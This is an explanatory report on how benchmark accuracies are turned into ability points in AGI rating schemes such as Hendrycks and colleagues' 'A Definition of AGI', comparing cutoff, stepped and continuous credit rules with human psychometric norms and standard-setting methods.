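# Cutoffs, partial credit and fixed points in ability ratings of AI systems

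## How test results become ability ratings

An ability rating is an AI system's score for one kind of mental skill, such as arithmetic or finding a path through a maze, based on its test results. Several ratings together form a profile, like a psychologist's report that scores a person's memory, vocabulary and speed separately. The evaluator uses a rule to turn the percentage of right answers into points. Suppose visual reasoning is worth 2 points and the rule is a cutoff at 80%. A system that gets 79% of the questions right earns no points, and one that gets 81% right earns 2.

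Those figures come from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). *A Definition of AGI* gives a system 2 points for visual reasoning if it reaches 80% on each of five tests. The paper defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI with at least the range and depth of ability of a well-educated adult. Its scale runs from 0 to 100, where 100 signifies AGI. The paper writes these scores as percentages, but this report calls them points to avoid confusion with the percentages from the tests.

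### Broad and narrow abilities

The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. Narrow abilities, at the bottom, are specific skills such as spatial scanning, which means searching a complicated picture or tracing a route through it. Related narrow abilities make up a broad ability, as spatial scanning and similar skills make up visual processing. A single general ability is at the top.

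Psychologists built this hierarchy by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at folding them, the two tests probably draw on something in common. Carroll re-analysed more than 460 sets of test data in this way for a 1993 book. He thought the evidence for the general ability at the top was overwhelming, but Horn never accepted it. The list of broad abilities also still changes. The latest edition of the Woodcock-Johnson, a large set of tests (a "battery") that follows CHC theory, splits long-term memory into two broad abilities, one for storing information and one for retrieving it, and moves auditory processing out of the main cognitive battery into an optional library (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025, *WJ V Technical Abstract*).

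In a test battery for humans, each test is assigned a place in the hierarchy of abilities. In one Woodcock-Johnson test, for example, the examinee hears a word and replies with a synonym or an antonym. Riverside Insights' *Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities Test Descriptions* lists this test under the broad ability of comprehension-knowledge and, within that, the narrow abilities of vocabulary and language development.

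Hendrycks and colleagues keep the two lower layers but replace the general ability with a sum of points. Three of their ten broad abilities concern memory: working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. The other seven are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and auditory processing. Each of the ten is worth up to 10 points, which the scheme divides among narrower abilities. In visual processing, for instance, perception is worth 4 points, generating images and videos 3, visual reasoning 2 and spatial scanning 1. The scheme fits human psychology only loosely in places. For example, auditory processing includes 3 points for the quality of a system's synthesised voice, for which the paper gives no CHC counterpart.

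### From accuracy to a total

The calculation starts with a test. The evaluator runs it and obtains the accuracy, p, which is the share of questions the system answered correctly. A credit function, f, turns that accuracy into a share of the available credit, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The evaluator multiplies this share by the point allotment, w, the fixed number of points that the ability can add to the total. After doing the same for every ability, the evaluator adds up the products:

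total = w₁ × f₁(p₁) + w₂ × f₂(p₂) + … = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ(pᵢ)

The small numbers identify the abilities, since each ability can have its own test, credit function and allotment. For the system with 81% in visual reasoning, f is 1 and w is 2, so the ability contributes 2 × 1 = 2 points. At 79%, f is 0, so the ability contributes 0 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues state their rules in words, one ability at a time, and the formula simplifies their practice. Some of their tests measure error rate or reaction time instead of accuracy, so a system passes by scoring below the cutoff. Many abilities have no fixed test, only a task description and a few examples, and a person tries the system and judges whether it can do the task. Even where they name a dataset, they usually treat a good result on it as necessary for the credit but not as proof of the ability. So p is sometimes a measured number and sometimes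 closer to an evaluator's judgment, and they accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. The arithmetic below deals with the measured case, where the effect of the rule is easier to see.

### Shapes of the credit function

The four shapes below cover most of what evaluators use or propose. To compare them, suppose that an ability is worth 2 points, guessing earns nothing, measured accuracy is exact, and typical educated adults score 80%.

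- All-or-nothing credit: f is 0 below a cutoff, c, and 1 from the cutoff upwards. Here c is 80%.
- Stepped credit: f rises in a few fixed steps, each with its own cutoff. Here a system gets half the credit from 50% and all of it from 90%.
- Linear credit up to a ceiling: f rises in proportion to accuracy and then stops. With the ceiling at 80%, f = p / 0.80 up to that accuracy and 1 beyond it.
- Graded credit with room above human performance: f keeps rising past the level of educated adults. Here that level earns half the credit, and the other half covers the range from 80% to 100%. So f = 0.5 × p / 0.80 up to 80%, and f = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − 0.80) / 0.20 above it.

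The last two are forms of continuous credit, in which every gain in accuracy within a stated range adds points. The table gives the points for four accuracies. In the last row, the four accuracies are one system's results on four abilities worth 2 points each.

| Accuracy | All-or-nothing | Stepped | Linear to a ceiling | Graded, with room above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
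| 79% | 0 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 81% | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Total out of 8 | 4 | 4 | 6.98 | 4.29 |

The same set of answers earns from 4 to nearly 7 points, depending on the credit rule. All-or-nothing and stepped credit happen to give the same total here, although the system at 81% gets full credit under all-or-nothing and half credit under stepped. Moving from 79% to 81% adds 2 points under all-or-nothing credit, nothing under stepped credit (with these particular steps), and a few hundredths of a point under the continuous rules. The much larger move from 40% to 79% adds nothing under all-or-nothing credit and almost a whole point under linear credit.

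The choice between the table's columns depends on what the rating is meant to measure. A cutoff works well when "can do the task" has a fairly sharp meaning, which a sliding scale would blur. A ceiling suits a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to know whether a system matches an educated adult, not by how much it exceeds one. Room above the human level lets an evaluator tell two very strong systems apart, but a full total then no longer means human level. Under the graded rule above, a system exactly as good as an educated adult at everything would score 50 out of 100. The rule also has a kink at 80% accuracy. Each percentage point above 80% is worth four times as much as one below, because half the credit has to fit into a fifth of the scale. A designer could remove the kink only by changing what human-level performance earns or where the scale ends.

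### Guessing, human performance and measurement error

Accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. The chance level is 25% on a test with four options per question and one right answer, and 50% on a test of yes-or-no questions. One common correction is (p − g) / (1 − g), where p is the accuracy and g is the chance level. It measures how far a system has come from guessing towards a perfect score. An accuracy of 40% on the four-option test becomes 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. On the yes-or-no test, 40% is below the chance level.

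This matters most for continuous credit. In the table, a system at 40% earned 1 point under the linear rule, assuming that guessing earns nothing. If the test has four options and credit starts at the chance level, the same system gets (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.27 of the credit, or 0.55 points. A high cutoff hides the problem because a system that only guesses would almost certainly fail anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues set most of their cutoffs as accuracies uncorrected for guessing.

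The human reference is the human performance against which an evaluator compares a system's result. Hendrycks and colleagues put human level on a test of logical deduction at 86%, so a system that scores 81% falls 5 percentage points short. On a harder test where educated adults averaged 70%, a system with the same score would be 11 points above them. The reference also depends on which people are chosen. "A well-educated adult" sets a higher bar on most tests than a sample of the whole population would, and the best tenth of a group sets a higher bar than the group's average.

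The test itself also introduces error, because it has a limited number of questions and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different result. A system's true accuracy, p, is the share it would get right in the long run over all questions of that kind. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. If the n questions are independent of one another, it is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a true accuracy of 80% and 100 questions, that is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. With 2,500 questions, it falls to 0.8 points. On the 100-question test, the difference between 79% and 81% is two questions, which chance could easily produce.

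### How human test batteries report abilities

Psychologists who design test batteries for humans turn results into ability ratings differently. The Woodcock-Johnson V is a particularly relevant comparison because Kevin McGrew co-wrote both it and *A Definition of AGI*.

Its makers began by testing a norm group, a sample of people meant to represent the population. As LaForte and colleagues explain, it had 5,837 members, from three-year-olds to people past 90. Each took roughly a third of the tests, and the researchers filled in plausible scores for the rest by statistical means. They then worked out the middle score at each age and how widely scores spread around it. When somebody new takes a test, the number of right answers first becomes a position on an ability scale, and that position becomes a standard score:

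standard score = 100 + 15 × (position − middle position for that age) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. Somebody exactly in the middle gets 100. Somebody one standard deviation above gets 115, ahead of about 84% of people of the same age. (The Woodcock-Johnson uses slightly different spreads above and below the middle, since people do not always vary equally in both directions.)

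The result also includes the uncertainty. LaForte and colleagues give each ability a reliability, r, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The standard error, SE, follows from r = 1 − SE² / SD², where SD is the standard deviation. For adults' visual processing, r is 0.90 and SD is 15, so SE is 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7.

Reports on individual people print a range next to the score. Wake Tech's *WISC-V Score Report*, a sample report for a widely used children's intelligence test, gives a visual-spatial score of 111, at the 77th percentile (as good as or better than about 77% of children of that age), with a 95% confidence interval from 102 to 118. The interval extends further below 111 than above it because it is centred on an estimate of the child's true score, which is a little closer to the average than the measured score.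 The *WISC-V Interpretive Report* from Pearson, the test's publisher, describes such an interval as a more accurate picture of the true score than the single number.

Human testing also has cutoffs. Riverside Insights' *Woodcock-Johnson IV Standard Score and Relative Proficiency Index (RPI) Interpretation Charts* labels a standard score of 89 "Low Average" and a score of 90 "Average", which is as arbitrary as any line at 80%. But the label accompanies the score rather than replacing it. The child in the Wake Tech sample has a working-memory score of 82, labeled "Low Average", and the report also shows an interval from 76 to 91, which extends into the average range. Nobody passes or fails, either. The scale is built so that half of all people score below 100 on any given ability, and psychologists don't conclude that those people lack the ability.

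A standard score shows where a person stands relative to other people, but not whether the person can do a task well enough for some purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether an AI system matches an educated adult, which is a yes-or-no question, and this partly explains why they did not simply use standard scores. Evaluators could still place AI systems on the human scale. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes something close to this, in which evaluators give the same tasks to AI systems and a demographically representative sample of adults, then locate each system within the distribution of the adults' results for each ability.

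A system's place would then depend on how much people's scores vary. If adults average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, converting accuracy directly gives a system at 81% a standard score of 115. On an easy test where adults average 95% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same 81% converts to a standard score of 30, which is below the floor of 45 that Pearson gives for some of its scores.

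## How the cutoff on a single test is chosen

The appendices of *A Definition of AGI* contain more than forty cutoffs on named tests, on subjects from everyday physics to reading a clock. Hendrycks and colleagues do not describe how they chose them, but comparing the cutoffs with the tests shows where most of the numbers probably come from. A few are human scores on the same test, some are grades on existing exams, and the rest are round numbers.

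| Test | Cutoff | Origin | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 (logical deduction) | 86% | Human result | Sufficient |
| FANToM (who knows what in a conversation) | 87.5% | Human result | Necessary |
| ToMBench (what people in stories think and feel) | 85.4% | Human result | Necessary |
| LibriSpeech (transcribing speech) | Under 5.83% word errors if clean, 12.69% if noisy | Human result | Required |
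| 13 Advanced Placement exams (school subjects) | 5 out of 5 | Exam grade | Sufficient |
| GRE essay (writing) | 4 out of 6 | Exam grade | Sufficient |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 85% | Round number | Required |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 80% | Round number | Required |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 85% | Round number | Suggestive |
| CoQA, ReCoRD, LAMBADA (reading passages) | 85%, 90%, 80% | Round number | Required |
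| LongBench v2 (reading long documents) | 55% | Round number | Suggestive |
| CoLA (grammar) | 60% correlation | Round number | Necessary |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 95% | Round number | Sufficient |
| MATH (algebra, geometry) | 90%, 95% | Round number | Sufficient |
| Natural Plan, BlocksWorld (planning) | 90% each | Round number | Necessary |
| VSI-Bench, MindCube Tiny (spatial memory) | 80%, 90% | Round number | Required |
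| Dual n-back (working memory) | 85% | Round number | Sufficient |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-R (recognising images) | 85%, 90% | Round number | Necessary |
| IntPhys 2 (spotting impossible events in videos) | 85% | Round number | Necessary |
| SPACE, SpatialViz-Bench, CharXiv, ERQA, ClockBench (visual reasoning) | 80% each | Round number | Required |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test (adapting to new rules) | Under 15 errors | Round number | Sufficient |
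| Stroop task (naming) | Under 90 milliseconds | Round number | Required |
| SimpleQA, Vectara HHEM (made-up facts) | Under 5%, under 1% | Round number | Required |

"Required" stands for tests where Hendrycks and colleagues write only that a system "must" or "should" reach the cutoff.

### Round numbers and exam grades

The table has 23 accuracy cutoffs that are multiples of five, and all except the 55% for LongBench v2 lie between 80% and 95%. Measured human results would not all be multiples of five, so these cutoffs are presumably judgments about what a good score looks like. Such a judgment can be reasonable, but it has no fixed relation to human performance. The PIQA and WinoGrande papers report human accuracy of about 95% and 94%, so a system can score about 9 or 10 percentage points below people and still clear the 85% cutoff on these tests, whereas on LogiQA 2.0 it has to match them.

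The cutoffs based on exam grades are better justified. High-school students in the United States take Advanced Placement (AP) exams after college-level courses and receive a grade from 1 to 5. The College Board, which runs the exams, has used panels of teachers to decide how many marks each grade requires. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among test-takers. But most of those test-takers are teenagers who have just spent a year on the subject, so the grade compares a system with a different group from the one in the definition. Many well-educated adults would not get a 5 in chemistry.

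### Cutoffs from human results

The reliability of a "human level" cutoff depends on who took the test, how many people took it and what they had to do.

*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reported the 86% figure for logical deduction on the original version of the test, whose questions come from China's civil service exam. The figure is the average score of three postgraduate students who answered 500 of the questions, so one unusually good or bad student can move it by several points. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same figure to LogiQA 2.0, a revised version.

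*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In its conversations, a character leaves, misses something and comes back, and the test-taker has to say who knows what. The human score comes from computer science graduate students, who answered 32 sets of questions in total and got credit for a set only if every answer was right. They got 28 sets right, which put "human level" at 87.5%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. One more failed set would have lowered it to 84.4%, and one fewer would have raised it to 90.6%.

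The students also had an easier task than the models. They answered three types of question in each set, while a model had to get five types right for the same score. (The other two repeated the same questions in yes-or-no form, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for people.) FANToM also produces several scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify which one has to reach 87.5%. One version of GPT-4 scored 90.3 on yes-or-no questions about who had access to a piece of information, but only 26.6% on complete sets, even when it reasoned step by step. Hendrycks and colleagues presumably mean the score on complete sets, since the human figure is for those.

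*ToMBench*, the other theory-of-mind test, has a larger human sample. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 graduate students, who answered its 2,860 multiple-choice questions between them. The human score of 85.4% is an average over eight kinds of task, on which the students scored from 70% (persuasion) to 97.1% (taking hints). Averaging by type of ability instead, which also brings in some extra questions, gives 86.1%. If a story counts only when every answer about it is right, the human score falls by 13.6 percentage points, to about 72%. The students worked in Chinese. Chen and colleagues cite research that language makes little difference to people on such tasks, but it did affect the models they tested. One version of GPT-4 averaged 73.5% in Chinese and 69.5% in English.

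The 55% cutoff for LongBench v2 looks lenient next to these. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) collected 503 four-option questions about long documents, and human experts got 53.7% of them right. The cutoff is slightly above that result and may well be that result rounded up. But the experts could answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes, and did so on 8% of the questions. Bai and colleagues also calculate scores that give such answers the 25% credit a guess would earn. That adds 2 percentage points and brings the experts to about 55.7%, slightly above the cutoff.

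Neither figure shows what an educated adult could do with enough time. The median document has 54,000 words, which takes more than three and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Question writers also had to make a question harder whenever an expert answered it correctly within three minutes, which lowered the human score. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% in 2024, so the best models had already passed the cutoff before Hendrycks and colleagues published it.

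Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The people who built these tests made all three choices. They wanted a rough point of comparison for their models, not a standard for AGI.

Whoever sets the cutoff must also choose which human score to use. All these figures are averages, so if each of the ToMBench students had taken the whole test, perhaps half would have scored below 85.4% and so failed at theory of mind. Hendrycks and colleagues accept a similar result, writing that a total of 100 represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything tested, not just somebody with a college degree.

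### Necessary, sufficient and suggestive tests

All-or-nothing credit needs an answer on both sides of the cutoff, but most cutoffs in the table settle only one side.

On LogiQA 2.0, a score of 86% is sufficient for the 2 points for deduction, provided that the system has not memorised the answers and still answers correctly when the questions are changed slightly. A system that scores 80% doesn't earn the points through this test, but it might still show in some other way that it can reason deductively. On ToMBench, the cutoff is necessary, so a system that scores 80% gets no points for theory of mind, while one that scores 90% may still fail to earn them. A score on a suggestive test such as LongBench v2 neither earns the points nor rules them out.

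No test in the table has both a low cutoff for failing and a higher one for passing. The range of scores left to the grader's judgment therefore extends to one end of the scale, from 0% to 86% on LogiQA 2.0 and from 85.4% to 100% on ToMBench. Two cutoffs would make this range easier to manage. For example, an evaluator could fail every system below 70%, pass every system above 90% and look more closely at those in between.

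Hendrycks and colleagues accept these gaps because they think the description of a task defines the ability, while datasets only illustrate the task. They therefore want evaluators to use the best tests available at the time. AI companies sometimes train models on material close to a well-known test, and a definition tied to that test would lose its value. But this approach conflicts with the table, where every exam grade counts as sufficient, along with the mathematics tests and LogiQA 2.0. The condition about memorisation only partly resolves the conflict.

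It also leaves no method for updating the cutoffs. If an evaluator replaces LogiQA 2.0 with a harder test of deduction, 86% no longer means the same thing. If the cutoff came from human results, the evaluator can at least test people on the new test. If it was just a round number, the evaluator can't work out the equivalent cutoff from it.

### How educational testing sets cutoffs

Schools and licensing bodies have been setting cutoffs for much longer than people who test AI systems, and they have procedures for doing so. The best known is the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, a psychologist who described it in 1971. A panel of subject experts first agrees on what a barely competent candidate is like, meaning one who only just deserves to pass. The panel then estimates, for each question, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of those chances is the cutoff.

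Suppose a test has three questions, and the judges estimate that the barely competent candidate's chances of answering them correctly are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The candidate's expected score is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2 out of 3, so the cutoff is 73%. If the judges thought the questions were harder and estimated 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the cutoff would be 1.8 out of 3, or 60%. When judges disagree, the panel averages their totals. Often the judges also discuss their differences, look at how real candidates did and then estimate again.

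Because the cutoff comes from the questions, a harder test automatically gets a lower cutoff. The AGI scheme has no such adjustment when somebody swaps one dataset for another. The method's weakness is that judges have to imagine the candidate. James Impara and Barbara Plake tested this in 1998 by asking teachers to estimate how their own students would do on a test. The estimates were not very accurate, and they were worse for borderline students than for the class as a whole.

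In the contrasting-groups method, judges who know the candidates sort them into those who have mastered the subject and those who haven't, without looking at their scores. Both groups take the test, and the evaluator looks for the cutoff that separates them best. Suppose there are 100 people in each group. With a cutoff of 70%, 10 of the competent people fail and 20 of the others pass, which makes 30 mistakes. With a cutoff of 75%, 18 competent people fail and 9 others pass, which makes 27. So 75% is better if all mistakes are equally bad. If failing a competent person is twice as bad as passing an incompetent one, the totals become 40 and 45, and 70% is better. Somebody therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before the method can be used to choose a cutoff.

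The AI ability schemes don't seem to have adopted either procedure, though Hendrycks and colleagues use one only indirectly, through the AP grades. Google's proposal has less need of one because it reports where a system stands among human results rather than a pass or a fail. Aguilera Briones asks who wrote a definition of AGI, who profits from it, who certifies results under it and who may revise it. Those questions also apply to cutoffs, but answering them doesn't determine where to set one.

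Either method would need changes. Evaluators can give the test to educated adults, so there is little reason to ask experts to imagine how such adults would do. Judges would still have to decide which human score counts as just good enough. For contrasting groups, evaluators would need a good number of AI systems that clearly have the ability and others that clearly lack it, but many systems are too alike to count as separate cases.

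A bigger difficulty is that AI systems fail on different questions than people do. Some ToMBench questions test whether the reader understands that nobody can imitate something they have never heard of. People got 93.3% of these right, while two versions of GPT-4 got 26.7% and 3.3% in English. A panel would treat such questions as easy, and a human candidate who scored well overall would almost certainly get them right. An AI system could reach the same total while getting most of them wrong.

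### Glass's objection and the replies

Gene Glass, an American educational researcher, thought that all these procedures shared a deeper problem, which is that there is no right cutoff to discover. Glass argued that skill comes in degrees and that no point on the scale separates incompetence from competence. He made this argument in "Standards and Criteria", a 1978 article in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, in response to the tests that many US states were introducing in the 1970s and that students had to pass to graduate.

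Glass reviewed the methods then in use and found that each was either arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. Some testers started at 100% and lowered the cutoff to allow for slips, but had no reason to stop at 90% rather than 80%. Others based the cutoff on other people's results, but then had to choose which people and which percentile. Panels of judges each had their own idea of minimal competence, and different methods could produce very different cutoffs for the same exam. Glass preferred to ask whether performance was getting better or worse, which requires no cutoff.

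The journal published several replies in the same issue. James Popham, a leading advocate of tests that measure students against a standard rather than against each other, pointed out that "arbitrary" can mean either decided on a whim or decided by judgment. Every cutoff requires judgment, but it doesn't have to be set on a whim if informed people think it over and look at how candidates perform. Ronald Hambleton added that teachers have to decide who is ready to move on, with or without an official cutoff. In 1994, Michael Kane set out the evidence needed to support a cutoff: a sound procedure, reasonably consistent judgments and agreement with outside information about the candidates.

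Popham's reply seems right, but it applies only to cutoffs that somebody has thought over and explained. Hendrycks and colleagues may well have thought over the 23 round numbers in their AGI scheme, but they don't explain their reasoning. The cutoffs based on human results do have a stated reason, but the evidence for them is weak, coming from three postgraduates in one case and 32 sets of questions in another.

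Hambleton's point is also weaker for AI than for schools, because a school has to decide whether a student graduates, while an evaluator can usually report that a model scored 81% in deduction without deciding whether it passed. A decision may become unavoidable when a contract or regulation refers to AGI, a case that Aguilera Briones discusses, but it would concern the whole system and wouldn't require a separate verdict on each test.

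### The case for cutoffs

There are still good reasons to want a cutoff. One is that guessing should earn nothing, but continuous credit can also ensure this if it starts at the chance level or, preferably, a little above it. When Bai and colleagues gave models the LongBench v2 questions without the documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o still got 33.1% right, against 25% for guessing. If credit started at 25% and rose evenly to 100%, GPT-4o would earn about 11% of the available credit without seeing the documents. Starting credit at perhaps 35% would prevent this without withholding all credit up to 55%.

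Faulty questions are another reason to give full credit below 100%, since they put a perfect score out of reach. When Bai and colleagues checked 70 of their questions, they found 68 completely correct, so even a flawless reader might get only about 97%. The LogiQA students' results may reflect the same problem. At least one of the three was right on 95% of the questions, but this would have been above 99% if each had made mistakes on 14% of them independently of the others. Their mistakes must have overlapped, either because some questions were hard or because the official answers were wrong. All this justifies giving full credit somewhat below 100%, but a ceiling on continuous credit does that too. It has no bearing on how much credit a system should earn below that point, and an error rate of 3% can't explain a cutoff of 80%.

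Cutoffs are also easy to use. Anyone with access to a model can run LogiQA 2.0 and see whether it reaches 86%, without the norm group of thousands of people that human test batteries need. A formula for continuous credit is just as easy to apply, because the ease comes from having a public test and a fixed rule. Two people who apply the same cutoff may also get different results, depending on how they prompt the model. On LongBench v2, asking Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step raised its score from 41.0% to 46.7%, while the same request lowered o1-preview's from 57.7% to 56.2%. Near the cutoff, a shift of almost 6 percentage points could easily turn a fail into a pass.

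The best argument for cutoffs is that a claim of mastery is a yes-or-no claim. Either a system can reason as well as an educated adult or it can't, and a rating of 0.93 doesn't seem to settle which. This argument is convincing for some tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for answering questions about a long film to a system that cannot process the film at all, and it is hard to see what partial credit would mean there. The argument is less convincing for most tests, because the definition of AGI makes only one yes-or-no claim, about the whole system. An evaluator could rate every ability on a continuous scale and apply a single cutoff at the end. Hendrycks and colleagues do roughly the opposite, combining dozens of yes-or-no decisions into a graded score, such as 57 points out of 100 for GPT-5.

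A cutoff does little harm when it falls in a wide gap between scores. On FANToM in 2023, the best general-purpose model got every question right in 26.6% of the sets, a model that Kim and colleagues had trained on the test did so in 53.7%, and people did so in 87.5%. Any cutoff from 54% to 87.5% would have given the same verdicts, so Glass's objection matters little in practice there. On ToMBench, the models' averages ran from around 40% to 75.3%. The best model would have passed a cutoff of 75% by 0.3 percentage points, but it fell short of the human level of 85.4%. Even a wide gap is temporary, because if models improve from 27% to 90%, some will probably score close to the cutoff along the way.

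## Partial credit and rules that combine several tests

For most abilities in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, points depend on several tasks or skill levels rather than a single cutoff. The evaluator marks each one as a pass or fail, then applies a rule to convert the results into credit. These rules vary considerably between abilities.

| Ability | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Each of five areas of mathematics | Rudimentary | 1 |
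| | Proficient | 2 |
| Speech recognition | Human-level on clean audio | 2 |
| | Human-level on noisy audio as well | 4 |
| Image and video generation | One, two or three tasks | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Science, social science, history (each) | One subject | 1 |
| | Two or more subjects | 2 |
| Visual perception | One to four of five tasks | 2 |
| | All five tasks | 4 |
| Visual reasoning | Some of the tests | 0 |
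| | All of the tests | 2 |
| Raven's matrices (verbal and visual versions, each) | Below the 50th percentile | 0 |
| | 50th to below the 90th | 1 |
| | 90th and above | 2 |

### Levels, tasks and subjects

The mathematics rating has two levels of skill in each area. In algebra, for example, a system earns 1 point if it can solve problems like those on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and a second point if it can also solve problems from school competitions. GPT-4 earned 2 points for arithmetic, 1 each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus, for a total of 4 out of 10. If the rating had given no credit below proficiency, GPT-4 would have scored 2, and its score would not have shown that it knew more algebra than geometry.

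The rudimentary level has no cutoff on a named test. A system that scores more than 95% on the word problems of GSM8K earns both points for arithmetic, but if it scores 94%, the grader has to decide from a few sample questions whether it gets 1 point. Probability and calculus have no named test at either level. In arithmetic, the rudimentary level covers calculation with numbers of up to five digits, while the proficient level covers word problems. A system can therefore earn both points through GSM8K without anyone checking whether it can multiply 2,405 by 61.

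Speech recognition has two limits on the word error rate, 5.83% for clean audio and 12.69% for noisy audio. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A system with error rates of 5% on clean audio and 13% on noisy audio passes the first limit and narrowly fails the second, so it earns 2 of the 4 points. In image and video generation, the evaluator gives one point each for simple images, complicated images and short videos. Each task is still all-or-nothing, but a system that fails one loses only 1 of the 3 points.

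Science covers physics, chemistry and biology, and a system that is proficient in any two of them gets the maximum credit. Hendrycks and colleagues cap the credit there because they want to test for appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. A system that is proficient in chemistry and biology can therefore fail physics without losing credit. Physics is also the hardest of the three to pass by exam, because it requires the top grade on two AP exams, while chemistry and biology require one each.

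The perception rating covers five tasks: recognising images, captioning images, captioning video clips, spotting what is wrong or missing in images, and doing the same in videos. The first task a system masters earns 2 points, the next three earn nothing, and the fifth earns another 2. A system that can only name the object in a photograph therefore gets the same credit as one that fails only at spotting impossible events in videos. GPT-5 has 2 points for perception, so it could have mastered anywhere from one to four tasks. If each task earned 0.8 points, the maximum would still be 4, and the rating would show how many tasks the system had mastered.

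### The percentile steps for Raven's matrices

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and chooses the missing piece. Hendrycks and colleagues use these puzzles to test induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples. They keep two private sets, each in a visual version and a version described in words. For each version, they average the system's percentiles on the two sets and convert the average into 0, 1 or 2 points, so induction is worth up to 4 points.

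Raven's matrices are the only test in the scheme with more than one cutoff on the same measure. The cutoffs are the 50th and 90th percentiles, which correspond to standard scores of 100 and about 119. Systems scoring 101 and 118 both earn 1 point, while a system scoring 120 earns 2.

The upper step is demanding for a definition based on a well-educated adult. The percentiles refer to "a human population", and Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how educated it is. If it is the general population, half of people score 0 on each version, 40% score 1 point and 10% score 2, for an average of 0.6 points out of 2. Well-educated adults would do better, but even if they averaged 115 with the usual spread, only about 39% of them would reach the general population's 90th percentile.

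Averaging percentiles can also give a different rating from averaging standard scores. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on one set and the 75th on the other. The average is 87, which earns 1 point. The corresponding standard scores are about 135 and 110. Their average, 122.5, is at the 93rd percentile, which would earn 2 points. The results differ because people's scores bunch together in the middle, so one percentile there is a much smaller difference in performance than one percentile near the top.

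GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for induction. It may have been above average on both versions, or it may have beaten 90% of people on one version and fallen below average on the other. The score doesn't show which of these quite different results occurred.

### The all-tests rule

Visual reasoning has the strictest rule in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues require more than 80% on each of its five tests: SPACE (a range of visual skills), SpatialViz-Bench (rotating and folding shapes), CharXiv (reading charts), ERQA (reasoning about physical actions) and ClockBench (reading clocks).

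Suppose that a system has a pass probability, q, on each test, meaning the chance that it lands on the passing side of the cutoff in one testing. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all k tests is q multiplied by itself k times:

chance of passing all = q × q × … × q = qᵏ

If a system must pass all five tests in a set and passes each independently with probability 0.9, its chance of passing the set is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so it fails 41% of the time. With a pass probability of 0.5 on each test, its chance of passing the set is 0.5⁵ = 0.03. To have an even chance of passing all five, it needs a pass probability of 0.87 on each.

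The chance of meeting the scheme's requirements differs greatly from rule to rule. The table gives the chance for each, using the same arithmetic and treating each subject as a single test.

| Requirement | Example | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of five | Social science | 81% | Over 99% |
| Any two of four | History | 69% | Over 99% |
| Any two of three | Science | 50% | 97% |
| Both of two | Theory of mind, planning | 25% | 81% |
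| All of three | Reading a paragraph | 13% | 73% |
| All of five | Visual reasoning | 3% | 59% |

Social science and visual reasoning are each worth 2 points and each involve five tests. A system with an even chance of passing each test would get full credit for social science about four times in five, but for visual reasoning only about one time in 30.

Requirements multiply quickly when a scheme applies an all-must-pass rule twice. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system's score for a family of abilities, such as memory or tool use, is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, the system must clear a threshold in every family. If there were five families with five sets of tests each, a system with a 0.9 probability of passing each set would reach the level 7% of the time.

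It is reasonable to assume the results are independent when one system takes five tests with different questions, because bad luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to the next. The assumption fails if something affects all the tests, such as a badly worded prompt. It also fails for people, since somebody who is good at one reasoning test tends to be good at the others. This correlation raises the chance of passing everything, because the same people tend to pass each test. If the tests were perfectly correlated, anyone who passed one would pass all five.

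| Pass probability on each of five tests | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 71% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 17% | 50% |

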